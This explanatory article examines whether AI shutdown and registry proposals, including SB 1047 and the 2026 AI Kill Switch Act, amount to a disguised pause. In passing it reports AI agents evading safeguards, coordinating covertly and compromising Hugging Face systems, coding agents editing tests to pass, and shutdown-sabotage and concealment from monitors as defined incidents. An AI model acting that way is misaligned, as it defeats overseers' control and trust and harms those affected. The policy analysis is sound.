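# The accusation that AI halt preparedness is a pause by stealth

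## What is halt preparedness, and what does calling it a stealth pause mean?

Halt preparedness is the effort to build the legal, technical and institutional ability to stop frontier AI, without deciding to use that ability. Frontier AI means the most capable general models, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train at great expense. Supporters want governments to know who is training such models, to be able to make a company switch one off, and to have some way of checking that a foreign rival has stopped when it promised to. Opponents often call this a pause by stealth, meaning a moratorium in disguise or the first step towards one. They include accelerationists, who hold that AI should develop as fast as possible and that slowing it would mean losing lives, wealth or national strength.

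The dispute intensified in the United States in July 2026. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and five days later more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in favour of having the option to slow down. The accusation contains at least three separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another, but both sides tend to argue as if it were a single claim.

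### The pause and the ability to pause

A statute cannot just refer to "the most capable models", because no company could tell whether it had to comply. Legislators instead use training cost, the amount of computing used in training, and the developer's revenue as proxies for capability. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, was aimed mainly at models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices. The smallest computing cluster the bill covered could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, and at that speed it would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has the same $100 million threshold plus a revenue test of $500 million a year.

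A pause, or moratorium, is a rule or agreement that stops the training or release of AI above some level, for a set time or until certain conditions are met. The word has been associated with AI since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it. The institute acknowledged in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) that nobody heeded the letter.

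Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have openly proposed a pause, using the word in their own summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would stop advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set its rules, and would ban superintelligence outright, with prison terms of up to 20 years.

Halt preparedness stops short of an actual halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that the current path of AI probably ends in human extinction, distinguishes the two in the *Summary* of its research on AI governance. An "off switch" is the infrastructure that would let humanity shut down unsafe AI projects and check that no one is running a dangerous one elsewhere. A "halt" is the use of that switch. MIRI argues for starting on the switch early because building it could take years, and because people who disagree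 about a halt can still agree that one ought to be possible.

A second argument comes from a recent case. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it pulled both models for everyone. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the department was most likely relying on export law and had never before enforced export controls over access to an AI model. The government lifted the order after several weeks, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, drew the lesson that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure."

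### The tools

A registry is a government record of large training runs, models, chips or data centres, compiled from reports that companies must file. Officials can use it to identify who would have to stop, and where. SB 1047 included parts of such a system without calling it a registry. It would have required developers to send the state's attorney general statements of compliance and reports of safety incidents, and operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a model covered by the bill.

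A shutdown mandate is a legal duty on developers or data centres to be able to slow, suspend or switch off AI systems. Politicians usually call it a kill switch, which misleadingly suggests a red button. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that a strong model runs across many machines, with no single plug to pull, and that companies are building layers of detection and response instead. At OpenAI, for example, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and the staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of the model, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control, and it required developers to have that capability before training began. The definition did not cover copies beyond the developer's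 control.

An emergency order power lets an official tell a company to use the switch. A law can include this power, the mandate, or both. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in every advanced model on sale in the United States, but Kennedy would let the companies decide when to use it, as The Express Tribune reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The June order was the reverse case because it commanded a company that had no statutory duty to have a switch ready.

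Chip-level controls build the means of halting AI into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, proposed an "operating license" for advanced chips, which would not run without valid authorisation.

Verification means giving each party to an agreement a way to check that the others have stopped. It is probably the hardest of the five to build. Anthropic argued in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever cheats could take the lead. The company added that a credible pause also requires settling what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

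These tools differ a lot in how much they restrain anyone before a halt. A registry requires some paperwork from a company. A chip that works only under a current licence needs continuous permission, so whoever issues the licences could stop AI development by failing to renew them.

### Three accusations in one phrase

The hidden-aim claim is that advocates of preparedness secretly want a pause. The slope claim is that preparedness makes a pause more likely, whatever its advocates intend. The equivalence claim is that a given mandate already works as a pause under another name.

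The accusation relies heavily on two old metaphors that differ slightly in meaning. On a slippery slope, a person takes one reasonable step, loses their footing and ends up at the bottom, where they never meant to go, without anyone having to push them. The thin end of a wedge slips easily into a crack so that the thick part can follow, and someone is usually driving it in on purpose. So "slippery slope" fits the slope claim by itself, while "thin end of the wedge" tends to bring in the hidden-aim claim as well, often without the speaker arguing for it.

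These claims are easily confused, as one response to the Anthropic essay shows. Anthropic had argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, titled its reply *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), replacing the option with a pause. The headline had some basis, since Anthropic had also written that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But it doesn't make clear whether the charge is that Anthropic wants a pause, that the option would lead to one, or that there is no real difference between having the option and pausing.

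Many complaints about kill switches are separate from the accusation of a stealth pause, because they would apply even if nobody wanted a pause. Senator Rand Paul, who blocked Kennedy's bill, asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for drug prescriptions. A critic writing in CyberScoop objected that both the AI Kill Switch Act and the Chip Security Act, a bill on semiconductors, would build a point of failure into technology that banks and power grids depend on. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) calls it dangerously unclear who would pull the switch, what it would shut off and when.

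### One registry law, three ways

A law could require anyone planning a training run above 10^26 operations to file a form with a federal office, giving the company's name, the data centre, the number of chips and the start date. The run could begin once the office acknowledged the form. If the office didn't respond within two days, the form would count as acknowledged.

Suppose the people who drafted a halt preparedness law privately want a moratorium but talk in public only about transparency. Forms accumulate for ten years, and no legislator ever proposes to do anything with them. The claim that the drafters hid their aim would be true, but the claims that the law stopped training runs and brought a pause nearer would be false.

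Now suppose the same law has honest drafters, who want statistics and would vote against any moratorium. A few years later, a model causes a disaster. Congress had assumed that a ban would take years to enforce, but the office has a list of every large run in the country, with addresses, and a ban passes within the month. Without the list, the ban would have failed. In this case the slope claim is true, though nobody concealed anything and the registry itself never delayed a run.

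In another version of the case, the drafters are still honest but forget the two-day rule. With four staff and no deadline, the office takes fourteen months to issue acknowledgements. Large training runs stop from the first day, so the claim that the law is equivalent to a pause is true, although nobody planned one. Industry is so angry that Congress repeals the law within a year and refuses to return to the subject, which makes a deliberate moratorium less likely than before.

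The usual defences therefore answer less of the accusation than the people making them suppose. A sponsor who sincerely denies wanting a pause answers the hidden-aim claim but not the other two. A lawyer who shows that the bill stops nothing on its first day has not answered the slope claim.

### What would count as evidence

The evidence for the hidden-aim claim is what advocates have said and written, in private and to other audiences, and who funds them. Citing MIRI doesn't support the claim, because MIRI says on its website that it wants a global halt and that, if this is not yet politically feasible, it wants to start with the off switch. The claim also has to be about particular people, because supporters of the same bill can have different reasons, and a foundation that funds a pause campaign may also fund a registry study by someone who dislikes pauses. Funding is therefore weak evidence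 of what a person wants, though it is a reason to look more closely.

To support the slippery-slope claim, a critic needs cases where a registry or standby power came first and helped bring about a later ban. The order of events alone is weak evidence. In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called for coordinated efforts to pace frontier AI development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). A critic could fairly point out that people who began with safety laws had moved on to slowing the technology. But the lawmakers cited the alarming recent behaviour of AI models, which could have led them to the same position without those laws. The comparison should also account for what governments can do without halt preparedness. The June order was issued without a dedicated statute, so they can already stop a model, though clumsily.

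The claim that a halt-preparedness law is equivalent to a pause can first be tested against the law's text, by checking what it would newly forbid developers to do. SB 1047 would still have let a company train a frontier model, provided it had a shutdown capability, a safety protocol and other protections in place. But it barred release where there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. That clause would amount to a moratorium on release if every frontier model carries such a risk, and would never apply if none does, so people who disagree about the risks of AI can't settle whether it is a pause by reading the bill. A measure's text can also understate its effect. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but it led to a worldwide shutdown.

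### The episodes in order

- August and September 2024: California's legislature passes SB 1047 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it, a decision that Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, discussed soon afterwards.
- 25 March 2026: Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announce a moratorium bill on AI data centres, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, describes as a "reasonable pause".
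- Early June 2026: Anthropic publishes its essay asking for the option to slow or pause.
- 12 June 2026: the Commerce Department's order takes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.
- 23 July 2026: Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduce the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917.
- 28 July 2026: "Pacing the Frontier" appears. The signatories ask the US government to help build tools to "pace" automated AI development, meaning to control its speed deliberately, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they do not call for a stop or a pause.
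- 16 September 2026: Paul blocks Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act in the Senate. In a Politico poll from the same day, which Frazier cites, half of US adults say that AI development should be paused.
- 23 September 2026: Sanders and Casar unveil the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, covered for Scripps News.

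## How did industry and accelerationist critics frame shutdown rules before the 2026 kill switch bill?

Between October 2023 and June 2026, before Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, critics fought a federal reporting rule, a California safety bill, proposals to build controls into chips and a federal testing scheme. They rarely called any of these a pause in disguise explicitly. More often they warned that a rule would ban models that anyone can download, or that it would grow into a licensing system. Some of their better arguments would have applied even to a rule that could never lead to a pause.

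### The 2023 reporting threshold

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training the largest models or planning to. The threshold was 10^26 operations, which SB 1047 later adopted. Companies had to describe their training plans and the measures they took to meet safety objectives. Anyone who acquired or built a large computing cluster also had to disclose its location and computing power, according to *The AI Executive Order*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The order in effect created a registry, but companies did not have to wait for a government response before they began training.

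Critics expected a licensing system because the order already contained most of what one would need. Officials would know who was above the threshold, and adding a permission step to an existing form looks like a small change. Critics were also suspicious because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, as the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out. Presidents have used the act to tell factories what to make.

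The clearest version of this slope claim came out of an exchange between the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and a reader. Mowshowitz, who worries about AI and was cautiously hopeful about the order, conceded in *Reactions to the Executive Order* that the reports could expand and that officials could add requirements that safety never needed. "I don't expect it, but it makes sense to keep an eye," he wrote. The reader asked why the best time to push back wasn't right then, if "death by a thousand cuts" was plausible. That is a fair point about tactics, since an industry can resist a reporting requirement more easily than an established agency. But it counts equally against nearly every rule, because almost any rule can be extended later.

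Other critics focused less on where the order might lead. In Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, Steven Sinofsky, who used to run Microsoft's Windows division, called it "premature and pessimistic" and a clear case of regulatory capture. Brian Chau, who writes the newsletter From the New World, cited an estimate that complying with the federal reporting rule could take one business up to 1,140 hours, or about seven months of one person's work. That would be a nuisance, but nowhere near a pause, for a company spending $100 million on a training run.

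President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so we don't know whether its reporting requirement would have become a licensing requirement. Its threshold did spread. When Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, defended the bill's 10^26 figure in 2024, he noted that the White House used it too. A federal threshold for reporting had become a threshold for safety duties in a California bill, which is slight evidence for the slippery-slope claim.

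### SB 1047 and open models

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the state Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. The serious dispute over the bill began after the vote.

The "full shutdown" duty left developers in control of shutting down their models. Under the text the California Legislature passed, each developer would set its own shutdown conditions in its safety protocol and would have to consider whether switching a model off might disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, and from 2026 they would have to hire an outside auditor every year. State officials could not order a shutdown themselves,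 but the attorney general could sue over a violation and ask a court for an injunction.

Opponents mainly charged that shutdown rules amounted to a ban on open models, a narrower claim than that they amounted to a pause on all AI. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and alter them. Developers can't recall those copies, so a law requiring them to be able to shut down every copy would make publishing a model illegal. The startup incubator Y Combinator wrote that the kill switch and the testing rules "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". More than 140 technology companies signed its letter, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Meta, which publishes open models, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", as quoted in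 the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected from outside the industry, worrying about what kill switches would do to the software that others build around a model.

Wiener answered in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that "kill switch" was an "evocative but misleading" phrase, because the shutdown duty covered only models within the developer's control. He added that the bill neither required a licence to train or release a model nor banned models above a certain size.

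Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, then read the definition more closely than Wiener had. In that summer's draft, the words about control applied to derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions of a model, but not to the model itself. On that reading, Wiener was wrong about his own bill. The version the legislature passed four weeks later applied them to both. The journalist Garrison Lovely's *Lies and deception* accused the firm of misleading the public about the bill in other ways, such as by claiming that developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly be dangerous. The bill had required only "reasonable assurance", and later reasonable care.

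The charge that the bill banned open models was wrong about the shutdown duty, but it had some merit against the bill as a whole because of the release standard, which would have been a better target for critics. The ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm also covered the risk from its derivatives, including copies that someone else had altered or combined with other software. The developer's tests also had to consider what later modifications could do, including the removal of a model's safeguards. A company that has published its model's weights can't watch for misuse or cut off a customer, as it could if the model stayed on its own servers, so the standard would have been much harder for it to meet. The bill eased this somewhat by excluding harms that came from information an ordinary person could find elsewhere, but a cautious legal department might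 still have advised against publishing. In *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, startups told Bloomberg Law they feared that companies like Meta would close their models to reduce their liability.

It would also have applied fairly soon. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted that Meta's largest model in 2024 had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, under half the threshold. Andreessen Horowitz put the growth in training compute at 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a successor would pass the threshold in about eight months.

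Andreessen Horowitz argued from the same growth rate that a threshold that looks high when legislators set it can end up covering everyone. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers" by their speed, and those limits would catch today's smartphones. Chau called the threshold a moving target for the same reason in From the New World's *Block SB 1047*. The bill partly met this objection with a second test, a training cost above $100 million, adjusted for inflation, and it required a state agency to update the computing threshold every year from 2027. The firm didn't trust the agency to use that power in the industry's favour.

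### Who was behind the bill

In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, the policy writer Dean Ball combined a slippery-slope argument with a claim about hidden aims. He expected "the gradual death of frontier open-source AI" because liability would make each release riskier and the state's guidelines would call for things that open developers can't do. He thought companies would stop publishing even without a ban.

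Ball then turned to the bill's sponsors. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 1047, had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time, and many fear that AI will cause human extinction. Ball reported that the center had earlier proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the bill's threshold.

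The proposal is better evidence than the funding, because the sponsor itself had asked for it. It suggests that the center would have liked a much stricter law. But strict rules for smaller models would not halt frontier training, and the proposal is weak evidence of Wiener's motives, which may have been his own. Ball's explanation was that effective altruists had been Wiener's allies on housing policy for years. That could explain their access to him, but it hardly shows a secret plan.

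Chau made the hidden-aim claim more directly in From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety*. He wrote that the movement had pushed to pause AI research and, when this met resistance, recast SB 1047 as a bill about bioterrorism. He had some support from the other side, as MIRI had complained that many people at other safety organisations agreed with it but in public "say the watered-down version of the message". This evidence is suggestive but second-hand. The quotation doesn't identify anyone, and people who hold an unpopular view often believe that others share it privately.

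Wiener answered this criticism in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Lofgren. He wrote that, whatever one thinks of "Terminator" scenarios, the bill addressed other dangers, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks on power grids or banks. He had also chosen not to require licences, although Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended licensing to the US Senate in 2023. A sponsor working towards a moratorium by stages might have been expected to require them.

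Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, and his message mentions neither the shutdown duty nor a pause. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large systems even for basic tasks, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. This is close to the position of the AI newsletter The Batch, which argued in *Innovation Can't Win* that governments should restrict harmful applications and leave the underlying technology alone. It differs considerably from the charge that SB 1047 was a ban in disguise. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

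Two years later, Wiener did ask for something closer to what his critics had suspected. He had by then written SB 53, a narrower safety law that California adopted in 2025, and in September 2026 he was one of the state lawmakers who called for pacing AI development. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by his office, describes an agreement that the companies would negotiate, outside parties would verify, and that would last until safety research caught up. The lawmakers were alarmed because OpenAI's agents had recently got around their safeguards, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of that had happened when Wiener wrote SB 1047, so his later position is weak evidence of what he wanted at the time.

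### Nvidia and the security objection

Critics of chip controls argued mostly about security. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a US lawmaker's mid-2025 proposal to stop smugglers from taking Nvidia's processors to China by requiring AI chips to verify their own location and making some unable to start up. A location check alone doesn't stop a chip from running, but a chip that won't start without approval is among the strongest halting tools available. The proposal aimed this tool at smuggled hardware, not at American AI companies, and if anything was meant to preserve America's lead.

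China then complained too. Its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" and said American experts had revealed that the company's chips could be tracked and remotely shut down. The security researcher Bruce Schneier reported the accusation on 7 August in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Nvidia responded that month with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted that the company issued the statement in both English and Chinese, as it was reassuring customers in China while lobbying in Washington.

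Nvidia argued that a switch built into hardware is a permanent flaw and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and that its chips run in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way in for the government. Researchers found flaws in it that could have let outsiders tamper with the system. Nvidia also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides that the owner shouldn't be driving. That comparison raises a separate worry about who gets to decide. It is the closest Nvidia came to the stealth-pause charge, though the company did not accuse anyone of wanting a pause.

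The security objection is strong against some switches but weak against others. Andreessen Horowitz used it in 2024 against SB 1047, likening the shutdown capability to a backdoor in encryption. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, and writing down how to do so gives a hacker little help. A command that reaches millions of chips in other people's buildings is a new target. The risk depends on where the switch is and who can reach it, not on whether anyone hopes to use it for a moratorium. Similarly, proof that a switch was perfectly secure would not reassure someone who feared a pause.

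### Sacks, the moat and the "FDA for AI"

In October 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor who served as President Trump's "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for the rush of state AI laws. This is the moat charge, which holds that an established company backs costly rules because smaller rivals will struggle to comply with them. Andreessen Horowitz had made the same argument about SB 1047, saying that large firms, unlike startups, have "armies of lawyers".

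The moat charge fits badly with the stealth-pause charge, though critics often make them together. A company that wants a moat also wants to keep training its own models, and the thresholds in these rules would have stopped the biggest developers first. The charges are compatible if a pause would freeze the market with today's leaders on top, but critics need to argue that it would. Altman's request for licensing supports the suspicion that big developers want a moat, but Google and Meta both lobbied against SB 1047, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported, and Google said the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.

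Industry money mainly funded arguments about cost and competition. Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, was backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others. It campaigned against a patchwork of state laws and early on targeted Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind that state's frontier safety law, arguing that such laws would make the country lose jobs and its lead in AI. That argument can be made against almost any regulation and doesn't require suspecting its sponsors of a hidden motive.

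Sacks also argued against delay. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which companies can share new models with the government before release. If a model passes a classified threshold for hacking ability, the government gets exclusive access to it for up to 30 days, according to Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*. The following week Sacks warned against going further and creating an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve drugs before they can be sold in the United States. He said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He called the mood around AI a "moral panic", but he also said he was open to evidence and described Anthropic's Mythos model as being at the level of a cyber weapon.

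By Sacks's own figures, a full 30-day hold would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the American lead. An earlier draft set the hold at 90 days, which would have used up a third to a half. These are upper limits, because a company can still train its next model during a hold on release. But if an agency had to approve every model, its delays would amount to a pause. Sacks was right to see this danger in FDA-style approval, but the order he was discussing did not set up such a system.

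Section 3(c) of Trump's executive order on AI testing states that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. But Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) noted that the order doesn't specify what happens to a company that declines to take part, which leaves agencies room to invent incentives. In comments that appear in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, Ball wrote that the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". Section 3(c) answers the claim that the scheme is already a licensing regime, but it can't refute the claim that the scheme will lead to one, since the next president can delete the section and keep the testing staff. Ball also predicted that officials would fail to agree on a better threshold than the 10^26 operations in Biden's order.

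### What delay costs

A general argument that slowing AI is itself harmful underlies these disputes. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made an extreme version of it in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wrote that slowing AI causes deaths and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, and a one-year delay pushes every benefit back by a year, the delay would lead to roughly 600,000 deaths. That is a huge loss, and the victims are real even though nobody will be able to name them. But suppose AI might also kill all eight billion people. The delay would then prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the probability of that by about one in 13,000. Anyone who thinks that the risk is serious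 and that delay reduces it even slightly will still choose to wait.

The better accelerationist argument is against the claim that delay reduces the risk. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that people who want to slow AI never explain why going slower would produce better decisions. He thinks American institutions are getting worse. If he is right, putting off superintelligence by five or ten years would leave it to a less competent government, and a delay of arbitrary length is as likely to end in a bad period as a good one. He also expects a government convinced of AI's importance to develop it for military purposes, as it has with other powerful technologies, rather than regulate it to a halt. He says something similar has already happened in the private sector, where warnings about superintelligence inspired the founding of OpenAI.

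This is also a slope claim, but here halt preparedness leads to a faster race. The June 2026 order fits it fairly well, since the government responded to a dangerous capability by securing early access for itself. The claim that nobody can say what a delay is for is weaker. Wiener and his colleagues tied pacing to the condition that safety research should catch up, which gives a delay a purpose even if one doubts that the research would catch up. Landau-Taylor also relies on there being no particular reason to expect superintelligence soon, and Chau argued in 2025 that AI research was running into diminishing returns, as mature fields do. Those views have held up badly. By September 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Even *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a letter from the publisher of The Batch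 that criticizes rules built on "science-fiction narratives", accepts that this time there is a legitimate risk, though it raises the concern that lobbyists will exploit it.

All of these losses come from stopping AI, and halt preparedness doesn't stop it. An accelerationist who objects to a registry or a shutdown mandate on grounds of delay therefore also needs the slope claim, that preparing for a halt makes one more likely. If a registry made a one-year pause five percentage points more likely, the expected loss on the figures above would be 30,000 lives, plus the paperwork. If it didn't change the chance of a pause, the only burden would be the paperwork. Preparation might even reduce the losses, by making an inevitable stop shorter or narrower than the worldwide shutdown of Anthropic's two models in June 2026.

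## What would the AI Kill Switch Act let the government stop?

If a shutdown mandate stopped AI development by itself, opponents of halt preparedness would not need the slope claim. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is a good test of this because it includes a shutdown mandate and also lets officials order a shutdown, which SB 1047 did not. The version before the U.S. House is 15 pages long and would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002.

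The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security switch off a model that a large company already sells, after that model has misbehaved, for as long as the Secretary thinks fit. It would not let the Secretary stop a company from training a larger model just because it might be dangerous. But the misbehaviour can be very minor, and a few loosely worded phrases could allow broader orders than the sponsors' summary suggests.

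### Which companies and models

The bill covers a company that runs an AI system above the $100 million computing threshold, or a product built on one, and offers the system to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must together also have taken in at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. The bill can therefore also cover companies that don't develop models. A software firm that sold $500 million of coding assistants a year, all running on another company's model, would probably need its own kill switch.

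The revenue condition may have a loophole. If "such technology" means a single model, a model couldn't bring its developer under the bill in the year of its release, because it would have earned nothing the year before. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the model would count from January 2027 at the earliest, and only if it had earned $500 million in under four months. If the phrase means large models in general, OpenAI and its main rivals would qualify every year. The wording allows either reading, though the sponsors surely intend the broader one, and a judge would probably prefer it to one that leaves the bill with little effect.

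Publishing a model's weights may not count as offering a hosted service, so a company that did nothing else might not be covered. A company that published the weights and also sold hosted access on a large scale would be covered, and would have to keep the ability to "shut down such technology". Unlike the final version of SB 1047, H.R. 9917 doesn't limit this duty to copies under the developer's control. Read literally, it would require the company to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers, so the complaint that shutdown rules ban open models has some force here. This may be a drafting oversight, since Lieu's concern in CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) was "advanced closed-weight models".

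Congress's dollar figures might not last long. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter. Each update would have to weigh the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies that could advance AI's national security capabilities, how companies release their model weights, and anything else the Secretary found relevant. The Secretary could therefore bring in much smaller companies or exempt large ones. But only Congress could change the definition of an incident, and without an incident the Secretary couldn't order anything.

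### What counts as an incident

The Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
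- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires anyone to get hurt or lose money. News coverage tended to make the bill sound narrower. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, described a loss-of-control scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the bill's definition does not require risk. It gives serious examples, such as a system that gains access to its own weights or disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure. But these are only examples, and one of them ends with "another high-stakes context", which could be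 read very broadly.

A coding agent that has difficulty repairing a program may instead edit the test so that the broken program passes. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI acknowledges that current frontier models do it. This is arguably a loss-of-control scenario, because the agent has pursued a goal that nobody intended. A customer who tricks a chatbot into writing fraudulent emails might produce another, since neither the developer nor the operator wanted the emails. On this reading, every company selling a frontier model has a covered incident most days and would owe the department a report on each one within 15 days. No agency could want that, and courts try to avoid absurd readings, but a Secretary who wanted to act against a particular company could easily find a reason.

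The bill's text is also narrower than its publicity. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes one over models that the government considers too dangerous. The text allows an order only after an incident has happened, however dangerous the model is. The government could therefore act against a model that had cheated on a programming test, but not against one that could design a plague and had so far behaved perfectly.

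### What an order could require

Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving whatever depends on it to an earlier version. The rules are due 90 days after enactment. The department's voluntary standards on how to shut a model down are due after 180 days, so companies would have to comply for three months before they saw the government's advice on how to do it.

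After an incident, the Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The company would have to preserve the model's weights, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance by audit or inspection. Because the company keeps the weights, it could later restart the model.

Unlike SB 1047, the Act does not list training among the actions a Secretary can order. But it says an order "may include" the listed actions, which leaves room for others. An order to stop inference could also stop some training, because in reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, and the company has to run the model for it to do that. Such an order would also stop the company from using the model internally, including to write code.

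The bill puts no time limit on an order and sets no conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary who issued the order to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request is considered denied. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill has no provision for suspending the order during the court's review, though appeals courts can ordinarily do that on request.

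Defying an order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, in both cases after notice and a hearing. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the penalties for 25 days of defiance could equal its annual revenue. A much larger company might choose to pay $20 million a day, but the Secretary could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

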